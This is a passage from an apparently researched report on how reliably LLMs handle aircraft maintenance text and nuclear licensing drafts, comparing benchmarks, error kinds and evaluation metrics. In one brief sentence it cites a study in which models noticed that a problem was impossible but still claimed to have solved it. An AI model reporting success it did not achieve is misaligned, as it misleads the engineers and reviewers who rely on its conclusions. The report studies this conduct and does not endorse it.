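The LLM never receives the text of a procedure, so it can put the wrong task first but cannot change a torque value. The preview is less reliable because a separate AI model produces it by reading the manual's pages. In a test on Airbus A320 and Boeing 737 manuals, that model averaged 1.85 wrong, missing or extra characters per hundred. Many of these errors may be harmless, but a wrong digit would not stand out. A mechanic who worked from the preview instead of the official page would lose the design's protection.

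Jo tested the ranking on 8,229 tasks from Boeing 737 maintenance and fault-finding manuals. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote 49,643 questions that a technician might ask, some with typing errors.

| Method | Correct task ranked first | Correct task in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 46.8% | 73.1% |
| Search by meaning | 60.7% | 85.3% |
| Search by meaning, reordered by an LLM (Llama 3.3 70B) | 79.2% | 91.6% |

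The LLM helped most when the question contained typing errors. On the maintenance manual, they cut the keyword search's top-five score from 88 to 63 percent, while the version with the LLM still scored 89 percent. Much smaller LLMs did almost as well, so an airline could run the tool on modest computers.

Jo considers the top five results the fairer measure because technicians routinely compare five to ten similar tasks, but the first result was wrong about one time in five. The system often failed on tasks with nearly identical titles, such as cleaning procedures that differ in their tools or steps. These mistakes are dangerous because a mechanic who opens the wrong procedure may not notice.

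Ten licensed technicians at a Korean airline also tried the tool. Jo gave them the official titles of ten tasks and asked them to search for each in their own words, once in English and once in Korean. The right task appeared in the top ten results in 90.9 percent of 197 searches (95.9 percent in English and 86.0 percent in Korean). Abbreviations caused some of the failures. One technician typed "l2 ceiling pnl remove" and did not find "Aft Entry Ceiling Panel Removal".

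A search took 18 seconds on average. The technicians estimated that they normally needed more than six minutes, and had needed about 15 early in their careers. Jo calculates a saving of over 95 percent from these figures, but the technicians made those estimates from memory, and the trial used an imitation of the viewer without the pressure of real work. The actual saving could be much smaller and still be worthwhile.

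The trial did not measure how often someone would choose the wrong procedure, which is a more important question. Participants knew the exact title they were looking for and could recognise it in the list, whereas a mechanic with a real fault has no such title.

### Copying words by their position

A mechanic may want an answer rather than a list of procedures. In *SEBRAG*, Signé, Belkacem and colleagues (2025) propose a way to provide that answer without letting an LLM write it. They work at Airbus Protect, a safety and security company within Airbus, and the University of Toulouse.

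Their system begins like ordinary RAG, by searching for the five most relevant passages. Software then numbers every word in them. The LLM returns only the name of a passage and the numbers of the answer's first and last words, and an ordinary program copies the text from the first word through the last. Because the LLM doesn't write the answer's text, it cannot alter a value. For the question "What is this aircraft used for?", the LLM should return 149 and 153, and the program would print "sporting, recreation and tourist flying".

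Signé and colleagues tested the method on 100 questions about the maintenance manual of a two-seat recreational aircraft. An LLM wrote the questions and people checked them. The answers ranged from a single pressure setting to the procedure for bleeding the brakes. The researchers compared their method with ordinary RAG, using the same two LLMs for both. They also compared it with smaller, older models trained to mark the answer in a text.

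In the first test, each LLM was given an exact phrase and had to give its position, which is simpler than answering a question. The LLMs almost always failed when the words were not numbered. With numbering, Llama 3.3 returned exactly the right phrase 59 percent of the time, and a version of DeepSeek-R1 76 percent of the time. In the other cases, the program would still have copied words from the manual, but the wrong ones.

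The answers to the 100 questions show a similar trade-off. For word overlap with the correct answer, Llama scored 0.48 out of 1 with ordinary RAG and 0.38 with extraction. DeepSeek scored slightly higher with extraction, at 0.37 compared with 0.31. Extraction raised the answers' agreement with the retrieved passages, as measured by a hallucination-detection model, from 0.84 to 0.94 for Llama and from 0.79 to 0.93 for DeepSeek.

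A second measure of hallucination, which used another LLM as a judge, gave mixed results and was unreliable. For a question about moving the aircraft on the ground, the judge classed three of six correct answers as hallucinations. Both tested LLMs date from around the start of 2025, so newer ones would probably locate phrases better. Signé and colleagues did not test the system with mechanics.

### What exact wording does not prevent

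Extraction prevents altered values and invented steps, but the extracted text may still not apply to the aircraft the mechanic is working on. Jo's tool does not account for the aircraft's configuration, so it could offer the procedure for a different variant. Outdated revisions are less of a problem for Jo's tool, which leads the mechanic to the official viewer, than for Signé and colleagues' program, which copies from its own store of passages.

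A short quotation can also leave out a warning. In the French test, the correct answer to "How to clean the fuel strainer?" was "with compressed air". If the next sentence of a manual limited the air pressure, an answer this short would omit the limit. *Beyond Maintenance Manual Multimodal RAG* (Ha and Islam, 2026) describes a system that did not retrieve the whole procedure for removing a cylinder from a Lycoming aircraft engine, because its search treats each page as complete and misses text that continues on the next. That system writes its own answers, but an extractive system with the same search would miss the same text. Showing the whole procedure, with its warnings, is safer than showing only the sentence that best matches the question.

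Nor can extraction correct the source. It would have returned the Beech 1900 drawing exactly as printed, with the drum the wrong way round.

The dent in the fuselage shows a more basic problem, because the manual has no repair for damage that deep. A good system would quote the manual's limit and tell the mechanic to stop and call an engineer. But Signé and colleagues acknowledge that their system cannot report when the passages contain no answer, and it might instead return the treatment for a shallower dent. Every question in both studies had an answer in the manual, so neither study measured this failure.

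After that call, someone has to write new text. The rivet spacing for this doubler is not in any approved document until the stress engineer puts it in one. An extractive system could find the alloy's properties, the fatigue regulation and earlier repairs nearby. It could also quote an earlier repair scheme word for word, but that scheme's approval would not cover this damage. Extraction therefore suits the mechanic's work well but leaves almost all of the repair design to people.

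### Writing as part of the engineering

People who see writing as a form of analysis think engineers should write up repair designs themselves. Their main example is the safety case (or assurance case), a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. To write one, an engineer has to state each claim, find evidence for it, and explain why that evidence is sufficient. Engineers often notice a weak step more easily when they try to put it into words.

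A stress engineer who writes down the design load for a repair doubler must decide which section of the fuselage the load applies to. If an LLM writes the sentence with the number already in it, the engineer only has to decide whether the number looks reasonable, which is easier to do but also easier to do badly.

Robin Bloomfield, a safety researcher at City St George's, University of London, distinguishes the struggle that makes a safety case good from the struggle that people overcome to produce a good one (*People struggle to produce good assurance cases… would AI do any better?*, 2025). Working out whether a fatigue test applies to a particular repair is probably the first kind, but an engineer loses nothing by no longer having to renumber 80 references. Bloomfield suggests that engineers should have to justify using AI for now, but may one day have to justify not using it.

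The argument is plausible, but writing does not guarantee insight. People wrote the safety assessment for the 737 MAX, yet they did not keep it up to date as the design changed. Engineers also reuse old files, and someone who changes the aircraft's number in last year's report may think no harder than someone who edits an LLM's draft.

### AI in nuclear licensing

Nuclear licensing is a good test of this argument, because a licence application is largely a written case for safety. Commercial power reactors in the United States need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The Department of Energy authorises reactors at its own sites based on a similar document, the documented safety analysis.

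There is strong pressure to write these documents faster. Dave (2026), in *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews*, notes that licensing took the small-reactor company NuScale roughly $500 million and seven years, compared with a goal of $10 million and 18 months. A presidential order set the 18-month deadline. The American Nuclear Society's *ORNL, INL make deals on AI for nuclear licensing* reports that the national laboratories at Oak Ridge and Idaho are working with private companies to develop generative AI that could help applicants meet it.

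Dave, of Argonne National Laboratory, also analysed more than 1,200 licensing documents and found that questions, audits and other exchanges of information dominate the NRC's dealings with applicants. Faster drafting would therefore save little time if the drafts raised more questions.

The most detailed published test comes from Idaho National Laboratory. In *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*, Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues (2026) used a Microsoft tool running GPT-4o to draft one chapter of a preliminary safety analysis for a hypothetical gas-cooled reactor in a real test building. The chapter describes the plant and site and summarizes the safety case. The team took the outline from an industry template, chose the source documents with safety analysts and design engineers, and wrote instructions for each section.

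Specialists who reviewed the chapter considered it an acceptable first draft and expected the tool to halve the work of writing such documents, though they did not base this estimate on a timed comparison. The chapter was also mainly descriptive, so the test provides little evidence of how well AI would draft the analysis of hazards and accidents.

In one striking error, the AI draft set the leakage limit for the containment building, which holds in radioactive material after an accident, at 10,500 cubic centimetres per second at the test pressure. The limit in the design document was 5,500, and no source supported the higher figure. A reviewer could find the error in a minute by checking the design document, but would have no reason to doubt the figure from reading the draft alone.

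Two newer models got the limit right when the team gave them the same section to write. On a scale from 1 to 5, the Microsoft tool averaged 2.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 averaged 3.3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 5. GPT-5.2 omitted the reactor protection system, which shuts the reactor down automatically. The test covered only one section, and stronger models have appeared since, so the scores are better evidence of rapid improvement than of what AI can do now.

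The team also found that the Microsoft tool's search settings affected what it left out. The tool divides source documents into passages that normally overlap slightly. Without the overlap, the draft described the reactor building well but did not reliably cover the cooling systems and other structures later in the outline. A reviewer has to notice that these structures are missing, whereas an engineer writing the section knows which ones they have yet to describe.

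### A 208-page document in a day

The other main US demonstration used Gordian, a tool from the company Everstar. Experts had already written a preliminary safety analysis for the Department of Energy's generic gas-cooled reactor, and Gordian converted it into a chapter of an NRC licence application. According to the Department of Energy, the tool produced 208 pages in one day, while a team would typically need four to six weeks. This comparison overstates the time saved, because the one day covers only generating a first version, not correcting it.

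Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026) describes several safeguards for the AI tool Gordian. The tool drew on the source documents and cited them, and experts wrote instructions specifying what each section needed, which regulations applied, and how the tool should check its output. An expert reviewer found the result consistent with a "Revision 0 document", a first issue that the team would expect to revise. The article gives no error count, but a department spokesperson said the tool needed to get better at distinguishing safety limits from operating ranges.

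An operating range is where a plant normally runs, while a safety limit is a boundary it must not cross. Confusing the two is serious. An application that gave one as the other would be wrong even if both numbers matched the source.

Companies have made larger claims with less detail. *NRC expedites Part 70 license application from Radiant Nuclear* (2026), a post by the nuclear investment firm Nucleation Capital, credits Microsoft's AI tools with cutting permitting work at the reactor company Aalo Atomics by 92 percent and saving an estimated $80 million a year. The post does not explain how anyone measured the reduction or checked the documents.

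### The AI Now critique

The best-known case against these projects comes from the AI Now Institute, a US research organisation that is often critical of the AI industry. In *Fission for Algorithms*, Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) argue that developers have misunderstood licensing, whose main aim is not to produce documents. They say the documents help to ensure that "those responsible for the risks should understand and control them", and record engineers' reasoning as they explored alternatives and concluded that the plant was safe. An AI tool could produce the record without anyone having done that reasoning.

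Guerra and Khlaaf cite an example from Microsoft's proposal, in which a user asks an OpenAI model to describe a picture from a nuclear application and make a similar table for another project. They point out that anyone who needed this help would not be qualified to do the work. They also object to the proposal's claim that AI can write for several regulatory systems as long as training data exist, because the claim treats licensing as only a matter of format and language.

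Their second concern is that an LLM can write convincing text that contains subtle errors, omissions and misread regulations, and that tiny mistakes in licensing can lead to catastrophe. They expect human reviewers to trust such text too readily. They think checking it properly would probably take longer than writing it without AI. They also warn that reliance on AI would weaken personal responsibility and the habit of learning from incidents, and that giving models sensitive nuclear data could help other countries or groups build weapons.

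Guerra and Khlaaf cite work by two NASA researchers on safety arguments more generally. After an FAA roadmap suggested that AI could generate certification documents automatically, Graydon and Lehman (2025) began a review to find out whether any science supported the idea, published as *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*. According to Guerra and Khlaaf, Graydon and Lehman found no study that compared the costs of different ways to write or assess these arguments, or that measured how automation affects the people who supervise it. Their review came before the Idaho and Everstar tests.

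The strongest argument against having AI write safety content concerns the purpose of licensing, because it holds however accurate the models are. Even a perfect AI draft could leave the operator's engineers with a poor understanding of their own plant.

Its evidence on accuracy is more dated. Guerra and Khlaaf cite a test in which GPT-4o and a Claude model answered fewer than half of a set of factual questions correctly, and compare this with the 95 to 99 percent reliability they expect of nuclear systems. But those models answered from memory, while the licensing tools work from supplied documents. To support their doubts about time savings, they cite a study in which AI made experienced programmers 19 percent slower. But that study tested tools from early 2025, and only on computer code.

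The AI Now Institute has since gone further. Its *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* calls for a federal ban on generative AI in nuclear permitting. The ban would cover the tedious parts of the paperwork as well as the safety argument.

### How developers reply

The Department of Energy responds to concerns about errors by pointing to human review. Its spokesperson told Nuclear News that AI would write drafts and experts would spend their time refining and reviewing them. The department also wants a dedicated tool for recording and resolving discrepancies. Khlaaf doubts that people will keep this reviewing role. According to the AI Now Institute, she told the news site 404 Media that a set of slides about AI in nuclear plants showed a more ambitious plan that included "the elimination of human intervention".

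Developers also point out that much licensing text is repetitive. The same pump may appear in a system description, a hazard table and several chapters of an application, and engineers have to update all of them when the design changes. Sinha Roy and colleagues want AI tools to draw on a single shared set of project data, so that they can find every mention of a part and check that the descriptions agree. Everstar's task was repetitive in another way, because it moved an existing analysis into a different regulator's format. Experts had already done the thinking, which weakens the argument that AI took it away from them. But the tool had trouble with limits and ranges, which shows that even reformatting can require an understanding of the plant.

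A third reply is that writing is not the only way to find gaps. The department's spokesperson said that Gordian could identify missing or inconsistent information that several rounds of human review might miss. Nuclear Engineering International reported that it "comprehensively identified" what the application still lacked. The articles do not compare its list of gaps with one made independently by experts, which would be the obvious test. A tool can also detect that a section has no figure for the coolant temperature but miss that the figure in the next section rests on a bad assumption.

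Parasoft, which sells software-testing tools and so has a commercial interest in the question, has replied to the NASA review. It argues that LLMs are useful for drafting test summaries, compliance matrices and diagrams of safety arguments, as long as developers restrict the models to sources that people can verify. This argument is reasonable for the summaries and matrices, but less so for the diagrams, because the test results in a diagram can be genuine while the conclusion drawn from them is wrong.

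The NRC planned to expand its use of AI in 2026 to support licensing, inspections and acceptance reviews, in which staff decide whether an application is complete enough to examine. If applicants use AI to draft applications and the NRC uses it to screen them, there is a stronger case for having at least one engineer write the central argument.

### What each side would let AI draft

The sides disagree most about text in a file that is neither a quotation nor a new judgement. The table shows what their arguments imply. Its third column follows Bloomfield's distinction between useful and useless struggle, because the AI Now Institute would exclude generative AI from nuclear permitting altogether.

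| Part of the file | Extraction only | Writing as analysis | Department of Energy and its partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved instructions and regulations | AI finds and quotes them | AI may find them | AI finds and cites them |
| Description of the plant or aircraft | AI quotes existing descriptions | AI may draft routine parts | AI drafts, experts review |
| Existing analysis in a new format | People write it | AI may help with layout, but engineers check the meaning | AI drafts, experts review |
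| Hazard analysis and safety argument | People write it | People write it | AI could draft more of it later, with expert review |

For the dent repair, an engineer following the third column would let AI list the references, fill in the aircraft's details and lay out the report. The engineer would choose the load, explain why the doubler can carry it, and decide how many flights the aircraft may make before the fatigue evaluation is complete.

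The engineer could then ask an LLM to look for gaps in the finished argument. This order lets the engineer keep the benefit of writing the argument and still uses the ability that the Department of Energy reports for Gordian. Graydon and Lehman also doubt that a system trained to produce similar-sounding text will discover new ways a safety argument could be wrong. But an LLM that finds nothing useful does little harm, unless the engineer takes the lack of findings as proof that the argument is sound.

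## How often AI gets aerospace text wrong

The three views depend on different assumptions about how often LLMs make mistakes. People who trust the existing checks can accept a fair number of mistakes in AI drafts, as long as engineers make about as many in their own. Supporters of tool qualification need a measured error rate for a defined task. People who want mechanics to read only the exact wording think any rewriting adds avoidable errors.

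Researchers have tested LLMs on aviation knowledge, maintenance manuals and airworthiness directives, but have rarely tested them on writing repair schemes or compliance documents. Most of these tests used models that newer ones have since replaced, but the results still show what kinds of mistakes occur and how easily a good score can hide them.

### Questions answered from memory

*CAMB* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) tested LLMs from several companies on 7,969 multiple-choice questions about aircraft maintenance, without giving them a manual to consult. One question asked which of four locations a certain power control component is installed in. Overall scores ranged from 57 percent to 69 percent, with the highest from a July 2025 version of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 scored 64 percent. Both companies have since released newer models.

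Scores depended heavily on the aircraft. The best model answered 82 percent of the questions about the Airbus A320's mechanical systems correctly, but no model reached 60 percent on the Hawker 800XP, a business jet. One likely reason is that the models saw far more text about the A320 in training. An airline therefore can't assume a tool that works well for one of its aircraft types will work for another.

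In another CAMB task, the models had to decide whether a fault description matched an entry in the manual that mechanics use to trace faults. About three quarters of the pairs did not match, so always answering "no" would have scored about 75 percent. Eight of the 13 model versions scored lower than that. GPT-4o also graded the models' written answers to 202 open questions, and scores ranged from 39 to 62 percent.

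*LLM Evaluation Based on Aerospace Manufacturing Expertise* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 2,480 questions about aircraft assembly, materials and structural steel. Each question had six options, and more than one could be correct. An answer counted only if the model chose all the correct options and no others. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash got 51 percent right, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 49 percent and GPT-4o 44 percent. A random guess would be right less than 2 percent of the time. All three models date from 2024 and are now obsolete.

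Liu and colleagues also used a score that gave one point for each correct option and took away three for each wrong one. On the materials questions, three of the 11 models averaged below zero, so they would have scored higher by leaving every question blank. This kind of score suits engineering better than ordinary accuracy does, because leaving a gap is usually safer than guessing.

A Google model wrote the test's questions, which may have helped Gemini, and experts reviewed only a sample of about 300. One experimental Gemini model scored 13 percent largely because the scoring software could not read its long answers.

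*Pre-Flight* (Brooker and Hughes, 2026) tests AI models with 300 multiple-choice questions about airport ground operations and aviation regulations. Brooker and Hughes add new models to the results as companies release them. They regard such testing as a precondition for using AI in aviation work that is not safety-critical, so even a perfect score would not support using a model to write repair instructions.

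All of these tests measure what a model remembers. Mechanics have to work from current data, however good their memory is, and a well-designed AI tool would look up the answer too. The scores are a reason not to let an LLM answer without a source, but we can learn little from them about how well it answers when it has one.

### Answers from a manual

The Cessna 172 system described earlier does answer from a source, the aircraft's manual. Ha and colleagues tested it with 400 questions about procedures, diagrams, warnings and specifications. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the questions and reference answers from the manual, and two maintenance researchers and two licensed technicians then checked them.

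In the study's first test, the search ranked the correct page first 69 percent of the time and in the top five 93.37 percent of the time. The second figure is the study's headline result, but it measures only whether the search found the page. The search did best on specifications such as torque values, for which the correct page was always in the top five. For diagrams, it ranked the correct page first only 47 percent of the time and in the top five 84 percent. Pages with diagrams often contain few words for the search to match.

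OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then received the five pages and wrote an answer. The model dates from April 2025 and was out of date when the study appeared in August 2026. The researchers compared 100 of its answers with the reference answers and reported an average similarity of 87.20 percent, but did not report how many answers were correct.

In one failure, the system was asked how to remove a radio antenna. It found the page with the diagram but missed the page before it, which had the instructions. According to the manual, the mechanic should switch off the master switch, remove four screws and their washers, and then pull the antenna away from the fuselage to disconnect its cable. GPT-4.1 instead wrote a five-step procedure that began with disconnecting the cable.

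The answer left out the step of turning off the master switch, so a mechanic who followed it might work with the power on. It listed disconnecting the cable before removing the screws, although in the manual the mechanic pulls the antenna away to disconnect the cable. It added a gasket step that is not in the manual's instructions. It also cited the manual's figures, which would make it look trustworthy to someone who did not check them.

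In another case, the search missed a caution about installing an avionics unit. The procedure continued three pages later, after two figures, and the caution was on that later page. A mechanic who asked only for the installation steps could easily get an answer without the caution and have no reason to suspect that one existed.

Ha and Islam used GPT-4.1 again in September 2026 for a system that also suggests tools. The LLM writes the procedure for a job on a Lycoming engine, and an ordinary program looks up the tools for that procedure in a table the researchers made. The system suggested all the necessary tools for six of eight questions. It omitted two special tools for a question about crankcase maintenance, and it suggested no tools for a question about cleaning, which required two hex keys. In both cases the LLM treated a general question as one about a specific task, so the program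 looked up too few tools.

Eight questions are too few to estimate an error rate reliably. With two failures, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 65 percent. The scoring also ignored the procedures themselves, so the incomplete procedure for removing a cylinder counted as a success because its tool list was right. In another successful answer, the LLM told the mechanic to record measurements in a checklist for a different engine model. Ha and Islam do not discuss the mismatch, so it is unclear whether it came from the LLM or the manual.

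### Airworthiness directives

Airworthiness directives are harder in one respect, because many concern similar parts and faults. *Edge-Deployed Generative Language-Based Retrieval for Aerospace Asset Health Management* (Rasaq, Siddula and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that works offline and answers questions from 50 FAA directives. It uses Llama 3.2 3B, a small model Meta released in 2024, because larger models made its portable computer unstable.

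Fidelity, the share of statements in an answer that the retrieved directives support, averaged 0.83, so about one statement in six had no support. A current model would probably do better, but an airline that wants to work offline on a small device may not be able to run one.

Rasaq and colleagues also ran the same model on a laptop, where its answers sometimes differed from those on the portable computer. When asked how to deal with insulation that could catch fire, the system on the portable computer recommended protecting and rerouting wires, while on the laptop it recommended reworking or replacing air ducts within six years. The researchers explain that the model had merged corrective actions from several related directives. This kind of mistake is hard to recognise because each action may be correct for some aircraft.

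Another question was about a seat back that could swing backwards because a pin had moved. The portable computer's answer was to reorient the pin according to the manufacturer's bulletin, but it left out the inspection and the 30-day deadline. The laptop's answer included both but left out the bulletin. An answer can omit a deadline and still get a perfect fidelity score, because the score counts only the statements in the answer.

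The best result in any of these tests came from a narrower task. In *LLM-assisted Data Structuring and Analysis for Improving Aircraft Maintenance*, a thesis at TU Wien, Drop (2026) used an LLM to extract the aircraft each directive applies to. With a fixed form to fill in and some worked examples, the LLM reached 93.84 percent accuracy at about 12 seconds per document, compared with 54.5 percent accuracy without them.

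The instructions and the form caused the difference of 39 percentage points. An error rate therefore applies to the whole system rather than to the LLM alone, which is a reason to freeze the instructions along with the model. Drop's result also fits the argument that a narrow task is easier to qualify.

People without expertise scored 57.7 percent on the same task. Drop's comparison shows that the guided system does much better than an untrained person, but an airline would give this work to an engineer who reads directives regularly. About 6 percent of the extracted information was still wrong. Wrongly listing an aircraft wastes some of the airline's time, but if the system leaves out an affected aircraft, the airline may miss the required inspection.

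### How a wrong torque value can score well

Several of these studies scored answers by their similarity to a reference text. Researchers like these scores because software can calculate thousands of them without an expert, but the scores can hide the mistakes that matter most. Suppose the manual has the first instruction in this table, and two AI systems produce the other two. Lockwire is wire that keeps bolts from turning.

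| Instruction | Words shared with the manual | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Tighten the four bolts to 450 inch-pounds and install new lockwire. | 11 of 11 | Yes |
| Tighten the four bolts to 540 inch-pounds and install new lockwire. | 10 of 11 (91%) | No, the torque is 20% too high |
| Torque all four bolts to 450 in-lb, then fit fresh lockwire. | 5 of 11 (45%) | Yes |

The wrong instruction scores twice as high as the correct paraphrase. A 200-word procedure with the same mistake would share 99.5 percent of its words with the manual.

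The Cessna study used a more sophisticated measure called BERTScore. It represents each word as a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in the sentence, pairs it with the closest word in the other text, and averages the similarity of the pairs. BERTScore would score "fit" and "install" as similar. But it would probably score 450 and 540 as similar too, because both are plausible torque values in the same place in the sentence. All the other words are identical, so the wrong instruction would probably still get the higher score.

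The Cessna study's scoring method can also penalize correct answers. Asked for the torque range of a tube fitting, GPT-4.1 correctly answered 450 to 500 inch-pounds and named the table. This answer scored only 0.866, slightly below the study's average, because GPT-4.1 wrote full sentences and the reference contained only the figures. The share of correct answers could therefore be much higher or lower than the average score of 87.20 percent.

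*Predicting Maintenance Actions from Historical Logs using Domain-Specific LLMs* (Kumar, Farahat and Gupta) provides more evidence that these scores can reveal little. The study took 2,859 fault reports from MaintNet, a public collection that includes a university flight programme's maintenance logs from 2012 to 2017. GPT-4o and six small open models had to predict what the mechanic did about each fault. GPT-4o averaged 0.871 on BERTScore, and the weakest model averaged 0.853.

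The same GPT-4o predictions averaged only 0.051 on BLEU, an older measure that counts matching sequences of words and gives identical texts a score of 1. Neither score measures how often the predictions were right. In one example, the mechanic had replaced a worn rocker arm and push rod on the exhaust side of a cylinder. One model's prediction mostly repeated the fault report and added that the mechanic should fit a new part. That prediction scored 0.895 on BERTScore, higher than GPT-4o's average.

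Kumar and colleagues then trained three of the small models on the maintenance logs. Google's Gemma 3 4B improved most, with a BLEU score of up to 0.078, and overtook GPT-4o on several measures. After training, it wrote more like the mechanics, but the scores don't measure whether the repairs it suggested were also better.

Another weakness of this test is that its reference answers record what a mechanic did, which may not be what the manual required. The researchers also left out 736 faults for which the logs contained between two and 19 different actions, and these are the cases where a mechanic most needs good judgement.

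### Dangerous answers that would count as successes

Other kinds of scores also miss serious mistakes. A dangerous answer could count as a success under any of the scores below.

| Test | What counts as success | A dangerous answer that could also succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Ha and colleagues, search | The correct page is among five | The LLM takes a value from one of the other four pages |
| Zhang and colleagues, translation | A BLEU score above 0.05 | The translation omits the word "not" |
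| Zhang and colleagues, open questions | The answer covers the main content of the reference | The answer also includes an invented step |
| Ha and Islam | The list of tools is complete | The procedure stops halfway |
| Rasaq and colleagues | The directives support each statement | The answer leaves out the deadline |
| Kumar and colleagues | The wording is close to the mechanic's | The answer names the wrong cylinder |

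The threshold for translations is especially low. GPT-4o's predictions on the MaintNet data would on average have scored just above it, even though they mostly used different words from the mechanics'. The two tests involve different tasks and languages, but passing such a test would not be enough for a maintenance organisation to rely on a translation.

The scores also treat all mistakes alike. A system that answers 98 of 100 questions correctly might misspell a part name in one of its two wrong answers and omit an instruction to turn off the power in the other. A system with five harmless errors would be safer but score lower.

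A low score doesn't prove that a system is dangerous either. Some low-scoring answers in these tests were correct but worded differently from the expected answer, and several systems used small or old models. People who cite these results against AI drafting and companies that cite them in its favour are both relying on tests that weren't designed to measure safety.

### What newer models still get wrong

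The tests of late-2026 models cover engineering problems, cockpit procedures and general reliability, not repair documents. They are still better evidence about current models than the older aviation tests.

*Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) reports a test that used both impossible engineering problems and similar solvable ones. A model could notice that a problem was impossible and still claim to have solved it. In the dent repair, an LLM might notice that the damage report gives two different depths, mention this in its working, and still produce a compliance document with a confident conclusion. An engineer who read only the conclusion would not know about the conflict.

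The same test also shows that a single run can hide differences in reliability. In one group of 25 problems, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved every problem in all three runs, while GPT-6 Sol, a different version, solved only 16 in all three. The first run had not clearly separated the two models, so a firm that tested each model once might have chosen the less reliable one. Astra's result is also good evidence that the best current models can be very consistent on well-defined problems, and the older tests would give little indication of this.

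*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) provides the most thorough evidence on consistency. The Google researchers wrote 544 questions that people find easy, arranged them in groups of four closely related questions, and tested 18 models. The best five models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8 percent when they had to be right across repeated tries and related questions. For the least reliable model, the gap between getting a group right at least once and getting it right every time was 80 percentage points.

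Such a drop is not surprising, because small error rates add up. A model that is right 97 percent of the time has about an 89 percent chance of being right four times in a row, if its errors are independent. Its chance of getting every figure right on a job card with 20 figures would be only about 54 percent. Current models probably copy figures from clean text far more reliably than that. But a firm should still judge the tool by how often it gets a whole document right, because one wrong figure can make a job card dangerous.

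Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers in the Google test. One question asked how many coffee mugs in a picture had no steam. Extra reasoning time helped much less with pictures than with text. Repair work often depends on pictures, since many older drawings exist only as scans and the Cessna system stores every page of its manual as an image. If a model misreads a rivet spacing on a scanned drawing, reasoning longer about the wrong number will not correct it.

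*HumanSightBench* (2026) contains similar results. On questions that required reading text in an image, the best model scored 45.3 percent, and all the models failed on the same 37.2 percent. GPT-6 Astra came first in more of the 21 abilities tested than any other model, but Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max beat it at recognising colours. A second model may therefore catch some of the first one's mistakes, but not the mistakes they all make.

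Both results give firms a good reason to test scanned drawings separately from ordinary text, but neither is an error rate for engineering drawings. Kelly and colleagues chose questions because a failure on them would be surprising, and a clean drawing with large figures may be much easier to read than a cluttered photograph.

*AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on carrying out emergency procedures in a simulated cockpit. The 73 tasks covered two types of aircraft and were based on the aircraft's handbooks. A model succeeded only if it completed the task without breaking a safety rule. The best model succeeded 72.6 percent of the time.

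In most of the failed attempts, the model achieved all the critical goals but missed at least one other goal. For example, it might deal with the emergency but leave a switch in the wrong position afterwards. Models also left out steps that they had performed in other runs of the same task. This is worrying for maintenance instructions, which have many steps that seem minor and are easy to drop.

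Some models also took actions that conflicted with the handbook, and their reasons were sometimes the same. If two LLMs share a mistaken idea about how aircraft work and a firm uses one to check the other, they may agree on the wrong step. Maintenance is a different task from flying, and a mechanic has more time than a pilot in an emergency, but both tasks require a model to follow the document for the specific aircraft when its training suggests something else.

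### Errors by consequence

A useful test would separate errors by the harm they could do to the aircraft or the people working on it. The six kinds below cover most of the mistakes described in this report, and the last column shows how well researchers have measured each kind.

| Error | Possible consequence | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong value or unit | A bolt breaks or comes loose, or a repair is too weak | No separate count in the aerospace tests |
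| Omitted step or warning | A mechanic is hurt, or a fault stays hidden | Yuan and colleagues found omitted steps in cockpit procedures, and Ha and colleagues give examples from maintenance |
| Wrong order | A mechanic damages a part or works on a live circuit | One example from Ha and colleagues |
| Wrong applicability | An affected aircraft misses a required inspection, or gets the wrong repair | Drop measured the accuracy of extraction from directives |
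| False citation | A reviewer accepts a claim that has no evidence | No measured rate |
| Unsupported justification | A weak repair stays in service for years | Rasaq and colleagues measured unsupported statements, but not in engineering arguments |

None of the aerospace studies reports how often wrong values occurred. This is perhaps the most surprising gap, because wrong values are easy to define and software can find many of them by comparing figures. The clearest published example is the leakage limit in the Idaho nuclear draft, which was almost twice the correct figure.

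The consequences of errors also appear at different times. A mechanic who gets two steps in the wrong order will often notice immediately because the part won't come off. A wrong torque value may cause trouble weeks or months later. An unsupported fatigue argument may go unnoticed for years, and by then engineers may have used it to justify repairs on other aircraft.

Errors of the same kind can differ in seriousness. A wrong value could be the torque of a bolt in the flight controls or the length of a screw in a reading light, and an omitted step could be the instruction to turn off the power or a reminder to clean the work area. Testers therefore need to record both the kind of error and whether it is critical, meaning that someone who acted on it could make the aircraft unsafe.

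One answer can also contain several errors. The antenna answer omitted a step, changed the order of the steps and cited figures that did not support its instructions. Counting it as one wrong answer would hide that a single missing page caused all three errors.

### A test that would settle the question

The most informative test would use real repair files, as the regression tests described earlier do, but cover repair schemes and compliance documents as well as job cards. Experienced engineers would determine the correct version of each document.

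The files should include some further problems that engineers meet in practice:

- a scanned drawing with small or blurred figures;

- two measurements of the same dent that disagree;
- a procedure that continues after several pages of figures;
- damage for which the manual has no repair.

Most existing tests include only questions that have an answer, so they can't show whether a system declines to answer when it should. Any rivet spacing that a manual-based tool gave for the dent would be a critical error, however reasonable it looked.

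Several current AI systems would then do the work with the settings and sources a design firm would use, and engineers would do the same tasks from the same files. The comparison matters because there is so little evidence about how often people make mistakes in these documents. An AI system that made critical errors in 1 percent of job cards would be better than planners who made them in 2 percent, but worse than planners who made them in 0.1 percent.

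Specialists would mark the documents without knowing who or what had written them. They would look for omissions as well as false statements, classify each error, and decide whether it was critical. The researchers would run each AI task several times and report the share of documents with at least one critical error. They would report results for each task and aircraft type separately, since a good average could hide poor results on fatigue analyses or business jets.

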